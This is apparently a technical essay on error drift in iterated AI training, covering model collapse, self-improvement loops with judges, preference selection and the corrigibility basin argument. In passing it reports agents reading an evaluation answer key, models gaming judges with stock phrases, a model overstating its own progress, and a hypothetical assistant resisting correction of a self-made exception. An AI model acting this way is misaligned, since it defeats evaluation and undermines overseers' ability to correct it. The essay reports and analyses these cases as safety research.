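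The more serious mismatch is that every learner in the model sees examples of the same kind, while the questions in iterated amplification change as the system becomes more capable. The distance d between two rules depends on which questions the training set contains. Suppose one round's questions include only cases where the cheaper design is also the more accessible one. Then d is zero for that round, and a student that starts again from the base model has only its prior to choose between the rules, even with a million examples. The next round inherits whichever rule it picks. A student that continues from its predecessor's weights might keep the access rule, because what the predecessor learned becomes part of its prior, but it would keep the predecessor's mistakes for the same reason.

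The chain settles at a different point if the original expert teaches some of the learners along the way. In the two-rule example with ten examples per learner, if the expert teaches a randomly chosen tenth of the learners, the expert's rule settles at about 92% instead of 40%. If the expert teaches only one learner in a hundred, it settles at 63%. But with a single example per learner, teaching one in ten gives only 44%, because learners drift away from the expert's rule before the expert teaches again.

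Iterated amplification has some of this contact, since the same person takes part in every round. But that person's decisions anchor only how the system splits and weighs the largest questions, because models answer the subquestions. Developers could anchor the lower levels too by having people answer a random sample of subquestions in every round, without help from the models. This would work only for questions that people can still answer unaided, and in later rounds the rules may no longer differ on those questions.

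## Measuring drift in language models with no outside check

Chains of language models drift too, and researchers can measure what each generation loses. In most of their experiments, each model trains on text the previous model wrote, and nothing checks that text against the outside world. Rare content tends to disappear first, and the remaining text then becomes less varied, which researchers call model collapse. These experiments involve distillation but no amplification, because no overseer improves the text between models. They therefore indicate how much damage an overseer would have to undo in every round.

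### Why rare content disappears first

Suppose a model writes 50,000 answers about public transport, and about one in 10,000 of them mentions passengers who can't use stairs. The next model trains on about five such answers. Even if it copies the proportions in its training data perfectly, its own 50,000 answers might contain three mentions, eight, or none. If there are none, the topic is lost permanently, because nothing in the chain can bring it back. The table shows the chance that a topic has vanished.

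| Mentions expected in the first batch | After 1 batch | After 10 batches | After 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.02% | 38% |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that such a chain ends with one answer repeated forever. The chance that a given answer is the one that survives equals its share of the original data. All the loss here comes from random sampling. Real models also lose content because they can't represent it or because training favours other patterns.

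The simplest case with numbers is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose a city's bus journeys last 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Each generation draws n journeys from the previous generation's curve and fits a new curve to them:

new mean = sum of the draws / n

new variance = sum of squared distances from the new mean / (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 makes the new variance correct on average. Dividing by n would multiply the expected variance by (n − 1)/n at every refit, a factor that appears in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026). With 100 draws per generation, 37% of the expected variance would be left after 100 generations.

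Even with the correction, the variance shrinks in a typical chain because chance errors in it multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With 100 draws per generation, the variance typically shrinks by about 1% each time, so after 100 generations the standard deviation is about 6 minutes. If the mean is still 30, the share of journeys within ten minutes of it has risen from 68% to 90%, while the share longer than 50 minutes has fallen from 2.3% to about 0.05%.

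A few chains with very large variances keep the average variance across all chains at its starting value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against relying on such averages, because developers of large language models usually run only one chain.

The mean also wanders. Its expected squared distance from the true value grows by the original variance divided by n in each generation, so when n is 100, it equals the original variance after 100 generations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the total error in Shumailov's theorem grows without limit because of this wandering, not because of the loss of variety. A single figure for drift therefore may not show whether a chain's mean is wandering or its variety is shrinking.

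### Replacing the original data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues' paper in *Nature* made model collapse widely known. Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a very small model with 125 million parameters, which they first trained on Wikipedia articles. They then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

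In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the usual experiments were unrealistic because they threw away all earlier data. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors on the original stories rose with every generation. When the output was added to all the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely new model output still got worse, though more slowly.

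They also worked out the errors for a chain of linear regressions, in which each model fits a linear formula to data from its predecessor. If c is the first model's error, then after n generations

error when replacing data = c × n

error when keeping all data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When developers keep all the data, generation i contributes only 1/i of it, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total over all generations never exceeds 1.65. The middle column below shows chains that discard old data but generate a larger batch each time.

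| Generation | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Training on all the data from earlier rounds takes more compute each round. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested a compromise in which the data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample, and found that performance declined slowly.

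*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites it as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Much of the dispute is about how to define collapse, and Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. A safety decision depends as much on the level at which the error settles as on whether it settles.

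Fresh real data can set the level at which the squared error settles. If each generation discards all earlier data but takes a share r of its new data from real bus journeys, the new mean keeps only 1 − r of the old mean's distance from the truth, so the growth factor for the squared error is (1 − r)². With 10% real data, the squared error settles at about five times the first generation's, and with 1% at about 50 times. This fits the remark in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) that small, fixed shares of real data seem not to be enough.

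Turgeman and Tirer prove that if developers also keep all earlier data, any fixed share of fresh real data eventually brings the estimates to the true values, even if nobody knows which data are real. But progress slows sharply when most new data are synthetic. When 95% of new data are synthetic, their model implies that halving the squared error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

These remedies are harder to use in iterated amplification, because fresh real answers may not exist for the questions in later rounds. Developers can keep the early answers, but a weaker overseer produced them, and a system that keeps training on them also keeps their mistakes. All the studies above treat any departure from the original data as damage, whereas amplification is supposed to improve on that data. Developers must therefore decide in advance which behaviours should stay the same.

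### A score that rose before it fell

The ten-generation experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how misleading early results can be. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, the current model continued 50,000 short openings. A fresh copy of the same base model then trained on the continuations, so changes could pass down the chain only through the text. The researchers ran every condition five times.

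One of their measures was how systematically sentences express meaning. For example, "Ana lent a pen to Tom" and "The driver sold a ticket to a tourist" have similar meanings and the same grammatical form. The score is the correlation between difference in meaning and difference in form across many pairs of sentences. Human-written text scores about 0.43.

In the LLaMA-2 chains that started from natural text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three, then fell to 0.31 by generation ten. The score may have risen at first because training cleaned up irregularities in the human text. To test this, Guo and colleagues also started chains from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

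By generation three, the chain that began with natural text had lost 18% of its vocabulary and 11% of its irregular verb forms, yet a developer who stopped there would have seen an improvement. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by then, though "went" lasted much longer. By generation ten, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, while simple subject-verb-object sentences survived.

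The researchers then tested whether filtering the training text would help. A random filter kept 70% of each generation's passages, and a quality filter kept the 70% that a separate model rated most useful for answering questions, drawing consistent conclusions and writing summaries.

| At generation ten (LLaMA-2) | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure score | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
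| Accuracy on new combinations of known words and grammar | 21% | 23% | 41% |

Random filtering made no significant difference, so the benefit of quality filtering came from which passages it removed. An evaluator from a different model family gave almost the same result. The quality filter preserved the properties it tested much better than other properties, but even with it, the structure score had fallen from 0.51 at generation five, a fifth of the vocabulary was gone, and irregular verb forms had dropped by 15%.

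The models are small and old by current standards, and the structure measurements cover only English. In principle, not every chain has to decay. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simplified model in which generations trained on generated data settle on a stable, structured dataset. That dataset may still lack things that the original contained.

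### The telephone game

Text can drift even when no model is retrained. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), copies of a model passed a text along a chain for 50 steps. Each copy rephrased the text, took inspiration from it, or continued it, depending on the task. The study covered six models and 20 human-written starting texts, with five chains for each combination of model, task and text. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader would need) and length.

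Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. Open-ended instructions such as "continue" made texts converge more strongly than "rephrase" did.

Perez and colleagues estimated these endpoints, which they call attractors, by fitting a line through the results of chains with different starting texts:

final value = I + s × starting value

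If s is between −1 and 1, the attractor is at I/(1 − s). Its strength is 1 − |s|, the share of the starting difference that the chain removes. Estimating s and I requires chains that start with different texts. For example, suppose texts that start with positivity scores of −0.8 and 0.8 end at 0.3 and 0.7. Then s is 0.25 and I is 0.5, so the attractor is at about 0.67 and has a strength of 0.75.

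The result of one step often did not predict the results of later steps. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. In amplification, copies of a model pass text to one another within a round, so developers should test whole sequences of calls as well as single calls.

### What the chain loses and what the message loses

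A message can leave out a fact because there was no room for it or because the writer never knew it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these causes with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, the player had to set two dials to match the patterns of flashing lamps. A designer could state all the rules of any game in 300 characters, and models given that statement nearly always did well.

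In the basic chain, eight agents each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. Each agent saw only the previous note and its own attempt. Liu compared this with chains that passed on more information and with a single agent that played all eight times. The table gives average scores out of five over the last four attempts for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten games where the basic chain lost most.

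| What the player has from earlier attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not measurably lower the score. Summarising the full record in one note lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeatedly writing notes from earlier notes lowered it by another 1.82. These ten games exaggerate the typical loss because Liu chose them for their large losses. Across all 56 games, the chain scored 0.64 points less than the single agent, and notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of that. With the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, a single summary lowered the score about as much as repeated summarising did.

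Writers in the basic chain were better at keeping existing conclusions than at reaching new ones. In gpt-6.1-sol's notes, a correct rule stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. A wrong rule survived 60% of the time, and the next writer corrected it 16% of the time. Asking writers to record their evidence or list open questions made little difference.

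The loss was almost zero in games that a single agent solved within two attempts, and large in games that took longer. One odd lamp may mean nothing until a player compares it with a later attempt, and by then the note no longer includes it. An overseer's final answers could leave out evidence in the same way. Developers could keep the full record of each round for later overseers to consult, but while one overseer can read the record of a small game, the record of a real chain may be far too long.

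### Comparisons that reveal drift

A comparison with the previous generation can easily miss drift. In Guo and colleagues' unfiltered chains, the structure score fell by about 0.02 per generation near the end, while repeated runs at generation ten ranged from 0.29 to 0.33. The drop in a single generation was therefore no larger than the differences between runs, but the total fall since generation zero was clear. Developers should keep the first system and its test results, and compare every later system with both.

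Developers need separate tests for rare cases. If a system loses all its skill on a type of question that makes up 1% of a test, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. On a 300-question test, a drop that small is well within the margin of error, whereas a test of 300 questions of the rare type would make the loss obvious. Developers have to write these questions before the chain begins, because a later system may no longer produce examples of what it has lost.

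Running several chains from different starting points helps identify the cause of drift. If the chains spread apart, as the means of the refitted bell curves do, chance is probably responsible, and more data per round should help. If they move towards the same endpoint, the models probably share a bias, and more data may only slow the drift. Guo and colleagues' natural and regular starting texts led to nearly the same final score, which suggests a shared bias. A control chain trained repeatedly on the original data, like the one in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), separates the effects of synthetic text from the effects of repeated training.

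### From text and skills to values

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* comes closest to measuring values, because it examines whether repeated training on synthetic biographies strengthens or weakens social biases. The telephone game's toxicity score is also somewhat relevant to values, but it measures rude or disrespectful wording, and a polite answer can still deceive its reader. Liu's chains measure knowledge of rules, and none of the agents had a reason to mislead its successor.

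Whether a value survives may depend on how often it appears in the training data. Politeness appears in almost every response, so it should last as well as common grammar. Corrigibility appears mainly in unusual situations, such as when an assistant finds its own mistake or an overseer tries to switch it off. If only five answers in a batch of 50,000 show it, the table of vanishing topics gives a 42% chance that all such examples will be gone within ten batches. The risk could be much lower, because a model may have learned the disposition in earlier training or may infer it from other answers. It could be higher if training rewards systems for finishing tasks without interruption. Developers could test this by putting every generation in the same unusual situations and counting how often it still accepts correction, which none of these studies did.

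## Running a self-improvement loop with a verifier or judge

Models tend to get worse over successive generations when each trains on everything the previous one wrote, so developers usually train only on the better answers. In a self-improvement loop, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier or judge selects the ones to keep, and the model trains on those. The improved model then starts the next round.

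The verifier can be an outside check, such as the rules of Go or a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Or the model can judge its own work. In the simplest version described in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one base model serves as both generator and verifier, with a different system prompt for each role. The verifier sorts the answers into better and worse, and the generator is trained to prefer the better ones.

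A model that judges its own work tends to accept its own mistakes. An outside check can expose them, but only if they are of a kind it tests for. A proof checker, for example, can't determine whether a theorem is the one somebody needed. The system must also be unable to tamper with the check or see the answers in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which agents with file access found saved results from previous evaluations and read the answer key.

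### How little correct data is enough

Boosting is an established technique that combines many classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate classifier. Each new classifier concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, proved a similar result for self-improvement loops. Each round has three steps:

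1. The model answers every question k times, and a checker keeps the right answers.
2. Questions without a right answer go to a weak labeller, such as a person, who gets at least a fraction β of them right. Nobody has to know which ones.
3. The next model trains on the kept answers, the labeller's answers and all the earlier data.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and β is 10%. In the first round the labeller gets 100 right. The next model learns those answers well enough to produce them in some of its k attempts, and the checker confirms them. The labeller then faces the other 900 questions and gets 90 right. After t rounds, the unsolved share is about (1 − β)^t, which is 35% after ten rounds and 1% after 44. Reaching an error rate of ε therefore takes about log(1/ε)/β rounds. With the weight on the labeller's data set equal to ε, the exact theorem requires

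T ≥ (ln(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1

For ε = 1% and β = 10%, this takes 74 rounds, and cutting the error to 0.1% takes about 23 more. With 7,000 questions, the model would have to answer each one about 175 times per round.

The theorem assumes that the checker never misjudges the model's answers and that the model reproduces the answers in its training data in exactly the right proportions. Its least realistic assumption is that the labeller still gets a fraction β right when only the hardest questions are left. If β started at 10% and halved every round, about 81% of the questions would never be solved. Amin and colleagues expect β to fall less if people can start from the improving model's near-misses, which is close to the hope behind amplification.

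The method was tested for five rounds on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The table's coding results are for the problems used in training.

| Training data | New maths problems | Coding, one try | Coding, best of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| All its own answers | 15.3% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Only its correct answers | 37.1% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers plus weak labels | 44.6% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

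The labeller was the original model, with a fixed number of attempts to spread over the remaining problems. As fewer problems remained, it made more attempts at each one, which kept β from falling. It also checked its attempts against the answer key and returned correct answers whenever it found any. When half its answers were deliberately wrong, the maths score was still 43.8%. On new coding problems, weak labels made almost no difference (32.8% against 32.0%). The theorem covers only the questions in the training set.

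### How strict the check must be

An accurate verifier can still be too lenient. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies this problem in linear regression. The model adds random noise of typical size σ to its predictions. A verifier that knows the true values accepts predictions within δ of them, and the next model is fitted to the accepted predictions.

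A single number illustrates the effect of δ. Suppose a bus journey takes 30 minutes, the model estimates 25, and its samples vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of five minutes. A verifier that accepts only values between 29 and 31 rejects about 90% of the samples, but the average of the rest is within five seconds of the true time. A verifier that accepts anything between 15 and 45 keeps 98% of the samples, and their average is about 25.3. With this second verifier, halving the error would take 17 rounds, even with unlimited samples.

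Sheen and Zhou prove that when δ is small enough compared with σ, and the initial error is no larger than the noise, each generation multiplies what remains of the squared initial error by at most (2/9)(δ/σ)⁴. This factor corresponds to a in the earlier recursion. The error b that each generation adds is proportional to δσ and to the number of parameters, and shrinks as the model generates more examples. With a loose verifier, removing a fixed share of the initial error takes at least some constant times (δ/σ)² generations, so doubling the tolerance δ quadruples this minimum.

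The noise in the model's answers is essential, because if the model always gives its best guess, the verifier has no better answer to choose. Without noise, a strict check mostly keeps questions the model already answers well. A stricter check also leaves fewer examples to learn from, so the strictest one isn't always best. When Sheen and Zhou trained models to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are, an intermediate tolerance worked best.

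The theorems apply to a simple model with a perfect verifier. If the verifier used an incorrect bus time of 32 minutes, a strict check would move the model's estimate to 32 just as quickly.

### How many rounds help

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" (Yuan et al., 2024) reported an early success for self-judging. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored its own answers and was trained to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public benchmark from 9.9% to 20.4%, although a language model also judged the benchmark. The win rate was still rising when the experiment ended.

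Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained for much longer in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved primary-school maths problems, and its reward depended on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely matching a model whose rewards came from the true answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model's solutions increasingly contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

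Adding three other models as judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the true answer worked better, at least on problems with a single right answer. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the judging prompts included the true answer, and fell only slightly when 1% did.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop called R-Zero for 15 rounds, also with a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model wrote maths questions, and another answered each one several times. The most common answer counted as correct. The question-writer's reward was 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that matched the most common one, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Questions on which half the answers matched were therefore rewarded most. Accuracy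 on separate test problems peaked at round four, levelled off, and began to decline at round nine.

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other work on majority-vote rewards. The answers and the rewards both improve at first, but prolonged training ends in a sudden collapse.

### Why the gains stop

One cause is a judge that is no better than the generator. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. About 56% of the accepted answers are then right. If the judge's mistakes were random, repeating the process would raise this to 79% and then 92%. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will accept the same wrong answers every round. A model that learns to reproduce the accepted answers then stays at 56%. The survey cites a proof that the verifier's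 accuracy limits how far such a loop can improve.

The model's answers also become less varied as the loop runs. In the coding experiment by Amin and colleagues, training only on correct answers nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first try, but barely changed the share of problems it could solve in 32 tries. The model had become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Once nearly all attempts at a question are the same, the verifier can no longer select better ones.

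Wang and colleagues measure this loss by training a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers. They then calculate

C(t) = average surprise at round t − average surprise at round t − 1

where surprise is how poorly the small model predicts the text. In the R-Zero run, C reached zero at round three, one round before accuracy peaked and six before the decline began. Four common warning signs, including the variety of phrases in the output, gave no clear signal. Wang and colleagues recommend stopping when C stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. The measure detects new text, not correct text, so a round full of unfamiliar mistakes would also score well.

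Developers shouldn't rely on the model's own account of its progress to decide when to stop the loop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its own prompt, and about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, even though no test had shown a fault. By version 50 it was mostly swapping labels, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", but it described a "remarkable evolution" in its explanation.

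A third cause of the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw is that the model learns to exploit the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its scores. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the program made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. Developers had tuned this judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of cases, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), scores can also rise while quality falls when a model repeatedly revises its output for a judge, even if the model isn't being trained.

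In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to raise their scores from a 3-billion-parameter judge by writing long answers and repeating themselves needlessly. Blocking some of these tricks led to others, but all of them worked less well on a stronger judge that was not used in training. A held-out judge can therefore reveal this kind of exploitation, as long as developers don't also use its scores to choose models.

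### Drift behind rising scores

A loop can improve a model's scores while changing behaviour that nobody is scoring. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index, which compares each new response with the first model's response:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures the amount of change. "Distribution" covers statistical shifts across many responses, and "structure" covers features such as length and layout.

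The loop stops when the index passes a threshold of 0.44, when quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles, or when the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high. It also stops after about 20 cycles, or if a response satisfies none of the stated constraints. Under that last rule, a response that breaks one serious constraint but satisfies nine minor ones would not stop the loop.

Sahoo and colleagues tested SAHOO on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B. Average quality rose by 18.3% on code, 16.8% on maths and 3.8% on truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, well below the threshold. But the truthfulness tasks still produced 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence, so a low average index did not rule out the failures the system was meant to prevent.

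This is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The paper describes no change to the model's weights. Each "improved model" comes from a new prompt based on the faults in the last response, so the experiment tests repeated revision rather than a chain of trained successors. The experiment also had no run without the safeguards, and the paper only argues that such a run would probably have drifted more.

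Several of the reported figures conflict:

- The share of tasks that converged appears as both 27.5% and 91.5%, although 173 of 189 is 91.5%.
- One task supposedly lost earlier gains 117 times, but no task could run for more than about 20 cycles.
- The total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 20 for every task, even though most tasks should have stopped much earlier.
- The thresholds came from six calibration tasks according to one passage and 18 according to another.
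- The paper defines its measure of efficiency as quality gained divided by drift. For truthfulness, the reported averages give 0.026/0.354, or about 0.07, but the paper reports 0.60.

The index has a more basic weakness, which is that it measures how much the text has changed, not whether the change is harmful. Correcting a wrong answer raises the index, while deleting "not" from a safety warning might hardly affect it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't detect faults the first model already had. The experiment doesn't show that 0.44, or any other value, separates safe drift from dangerous drift.

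### A small bias that selects its own evidence

Drift can also come from the choice of training data. Quintin Pope, writing about AI systems that help train their successors, gives the example of a model with a slight bias against a demographic group that is used to remove "factually implausible" texts from the next model's training data. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group and keeps slightly too many hostile ones. The next model learns a stronger bias from this data and filters its own successor's data even more unfairly.

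Suppose the data start with equal numbers of favourable and hostile texts, and each model filters the texts the previous model kept. If every filter raises the ratio of hostile to favourable texts by 5%, hostile texts make up 62% of the data after ten rounds and 73% after 20. This calculation keeps the filter's bias constant, whereas in Pope's example the bias grows. Pope expects the same mechanism to strengthen factual beliefs, political attitudes and preferences for a particular writing style.

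This is a hypothetical example, and a filter with an outside source of facts might correct the bias. To find changes that nobody thought to test for, Pope suggests mixing texts from the earlier and later models, grouping them by topic, and checking which model wrote most of each group. If 90% of the positive statements about geese came from the later model, training has probably made it write more positively about geese. Unlike SAHOO's index, this method would show developers what had changed, so they could decide whether it mattered.

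### When the people selecting want different things

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, studied a loop with two sets of human preferences. A model's owner selects some of its outputs for training, and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to share. Those shared outputs join the data for the next round. The owner and the public both use Bradley–Terry selection, in which an output with reward r is chosen from a pool with probability proportional to e^r.

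Repeated selection turns slight preferences into near certainties. An answer with a reward advantage of 0.1 over another wins only 52.5% of direct comparisons. But when answers are selected from large pools, each selection multiplies the ratio of the favoured answer to the other by e^0.1, so after 50 selections that ratio is 148 times what it was at the start.

If the owner and the public share some favourite outputs, only those survive in the long run. For example, if a transit company favours cheap designs and passengers favour accessible ones, the model ends up proposing only designs that are top choices for both. If they share no favourites, the owner's favourites survive and the public's preferences decide only among those. The impossibility theorem states that when their favourites differ, the loop can't have all of these properties:

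- Outputs that only one side favours keep a lasting share.
- The owner and the public have equal influence.
- The final result doesn't depend on the first model.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. Their convergence results are more pessimistic, because variety, the first property, is lost whenever the favourites differ. Accepting unequal influence or dependence on the first model would not by itself restore it.

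The owner's dominance depends on the assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. If both selections shaped the next model equally and the pools were large, their order wouldn't matter, and the stronger preference would dominate. The experiments are also modest. In one, GPT-2 models produced sentences for an owner and a public that each preferred a certain length. When both preferred four words, the average length settled at four within ten rounds.

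The theory also assumes that preferences never change and that the original data become a negligible share of the total. Developers could prevent the latter by drawing a tenth of every training set from the original data. An answer that made up 1% of that data would then never fall below about 0.1% of the training set, even if neither side ever selected it.

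## Judging whether the overseer's values hold up

Original data can preserve people's answers to old questions, but later rounds raise questions that those people never considered. A transit planner with twenty years' experience of weighing fares against waiting times can probably judge that trade-off well. In a later round, the planner might be asked whether the network should predict which passengers will cause crowding and nudge them into staying at home. Nobody has comparable experience with that question, but the planner will still give an answer, and the next system will learn that answer as correct, just as it learned the answers about fares.

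### When familiar judgement runs out

Wei Dai argues that people have safety problems like those of machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Those tests come from ordinary life, in which a person can be fair to colleagues and kind to neighbours for decades without ever facing sudden, enormous power. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai gives other examples of dangerous new decisions, such as which AI-enabled experiences are safe, how far to alter one's own mind, and how to treat messages that an AI system may have optimised to persuade.

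A well-meaning system can trigger these failures. A search through millions of designs can exploit quirks in the planner's taste, just as it can exploit a system's faulty ratings. Somebody else's system might do this on purpose, and it would have an advantage because it is easy to measure whether a person has changed their mind but hard to teach a system to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

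People can compare their quick reactions with slow, explicit reasoning, which has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, and become suspicious when the two disagree. The comparison fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want.

It also works less well when people see only small pieces of a task, as they may in iterated amplification. Suppose ten people each review one proposal to cut evening services by 3% in return for better daytime ones. Each cut looks harmless, so nobody feels uneasy. Together the cuts remove about 26% of evening services, a total that all ten might have refused if asked. The next system learns from ten examples that such cuts are acceptable.

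### Christiano's basin of attraction

*Corrigibility* (2017) gives Christiano's main reason for expecting errors in values to shrink. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it values an hour of passengers' time at $18 when the overseer values it at $20, its successor will use $18 too, and any new mistake will add to the old one. A corrigible agent wants successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may also believe the overseer's figure is $18, but it knows the overseer would want a wrong figure corrected, so it helps the overseer find out whether the figure is wrong.

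Many slightly wrong starting points would then lead to the same good outcome, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction. He thought the starting point would be fairly easy to reach, because a system doesn't need to know someone well to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. He also applied the argument to amplification. A group of copies may drift, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility.

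An agent that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values may stop accepting it when those values differ slightly from the overseer's. Christiano's agent instead accepts correction because the overseer currently wants it to. He called his argument informal and acknowledged that corrigibility learned in training can't by itself protect against inputs that make the system fail.

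In the recursion used earlier, Christiano's claim is that corrigibility keeps the growth factor for errors in values below one. Suppose the error in the value of passengers' time starts at $2 and each round adds 50 cents. The table compares a chain that corrects nothing with one that corrects half of the existing error every round. In the last column, corrigibility drifts, which means that the first system corrects half the error but the share corrected then falls by a tenth every round.

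| Rounds | No correction | Half corrected | Correction weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.50 | $1.13 | $1.29 |
| 10 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $1.98 |
| 20 | $12.00 | $1.00 | $3.99 |

After three rounds, the last two chains look almost equally healthy. But in the chain where correction weakens, the growth factor rises from one half towards one, and the error starts to rise in round four.

Developers could also measure this growth factor by planting errors. They would give otherwise identical systems slightly wrong values and let each help an overseer train a successor. The factor is below one if only part of the planted error survives. A control group, whose successors only copy the old system's answers, would show how much of any improvement came from corrigibility. Some of the planted errors should be a slight reluctance to accept correction, because that reluctance drives the results in the last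 column. The test would also have to run for many rounds and include questions far from the overseer's experience.

Little of this work exists. Max Harms, who proposes training systems with corrigibility as their only goal, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it.

### What would pull a drifting system back

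When developers train a system to make money, they can measure its earnings, so training removes habits that lower them. They have no such measure of corrigibility, because a corrigible system and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons and receive the same score. Until someone can measure motives, perhaps with tools that inspect a model's internal workings, keeping the system corrigible depends on its own wish to stay that way and its ability to notice when it is changing. Further learning could weaken either of these.

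Suppose an assistant learns that the planner cares about the safety of night-shift nurses, and gradually comes to care about it too. It resolves to follow every instruction except one that would cut the nurses' buses. The planner doesn't intend to cut them, so the assistant still follows at least 99.9% of instructions. But if the planner tries to remove the exception, the assistant has a reason to resist. Measured by how often it follows instructions, the assistant is very close to corrigible, but it may lie outside the basin.

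One version of the objection relies on the number of ways a system can change. A network with a million parameters can drift in a million directions, and a basin of attraction exists only if something pulls the network back in every one. As it stands, this argument is too strong, since it would apply equally to any other property, including being dangerous. A single reason can also cover many directions. Someone who doesn't want to become a murderer will refuse every pill that would make murder more appealing, all for that same reason. But they can refuse only the changes they recognise beforehand, and nobody knows in advance how reading a book will change their opinions.

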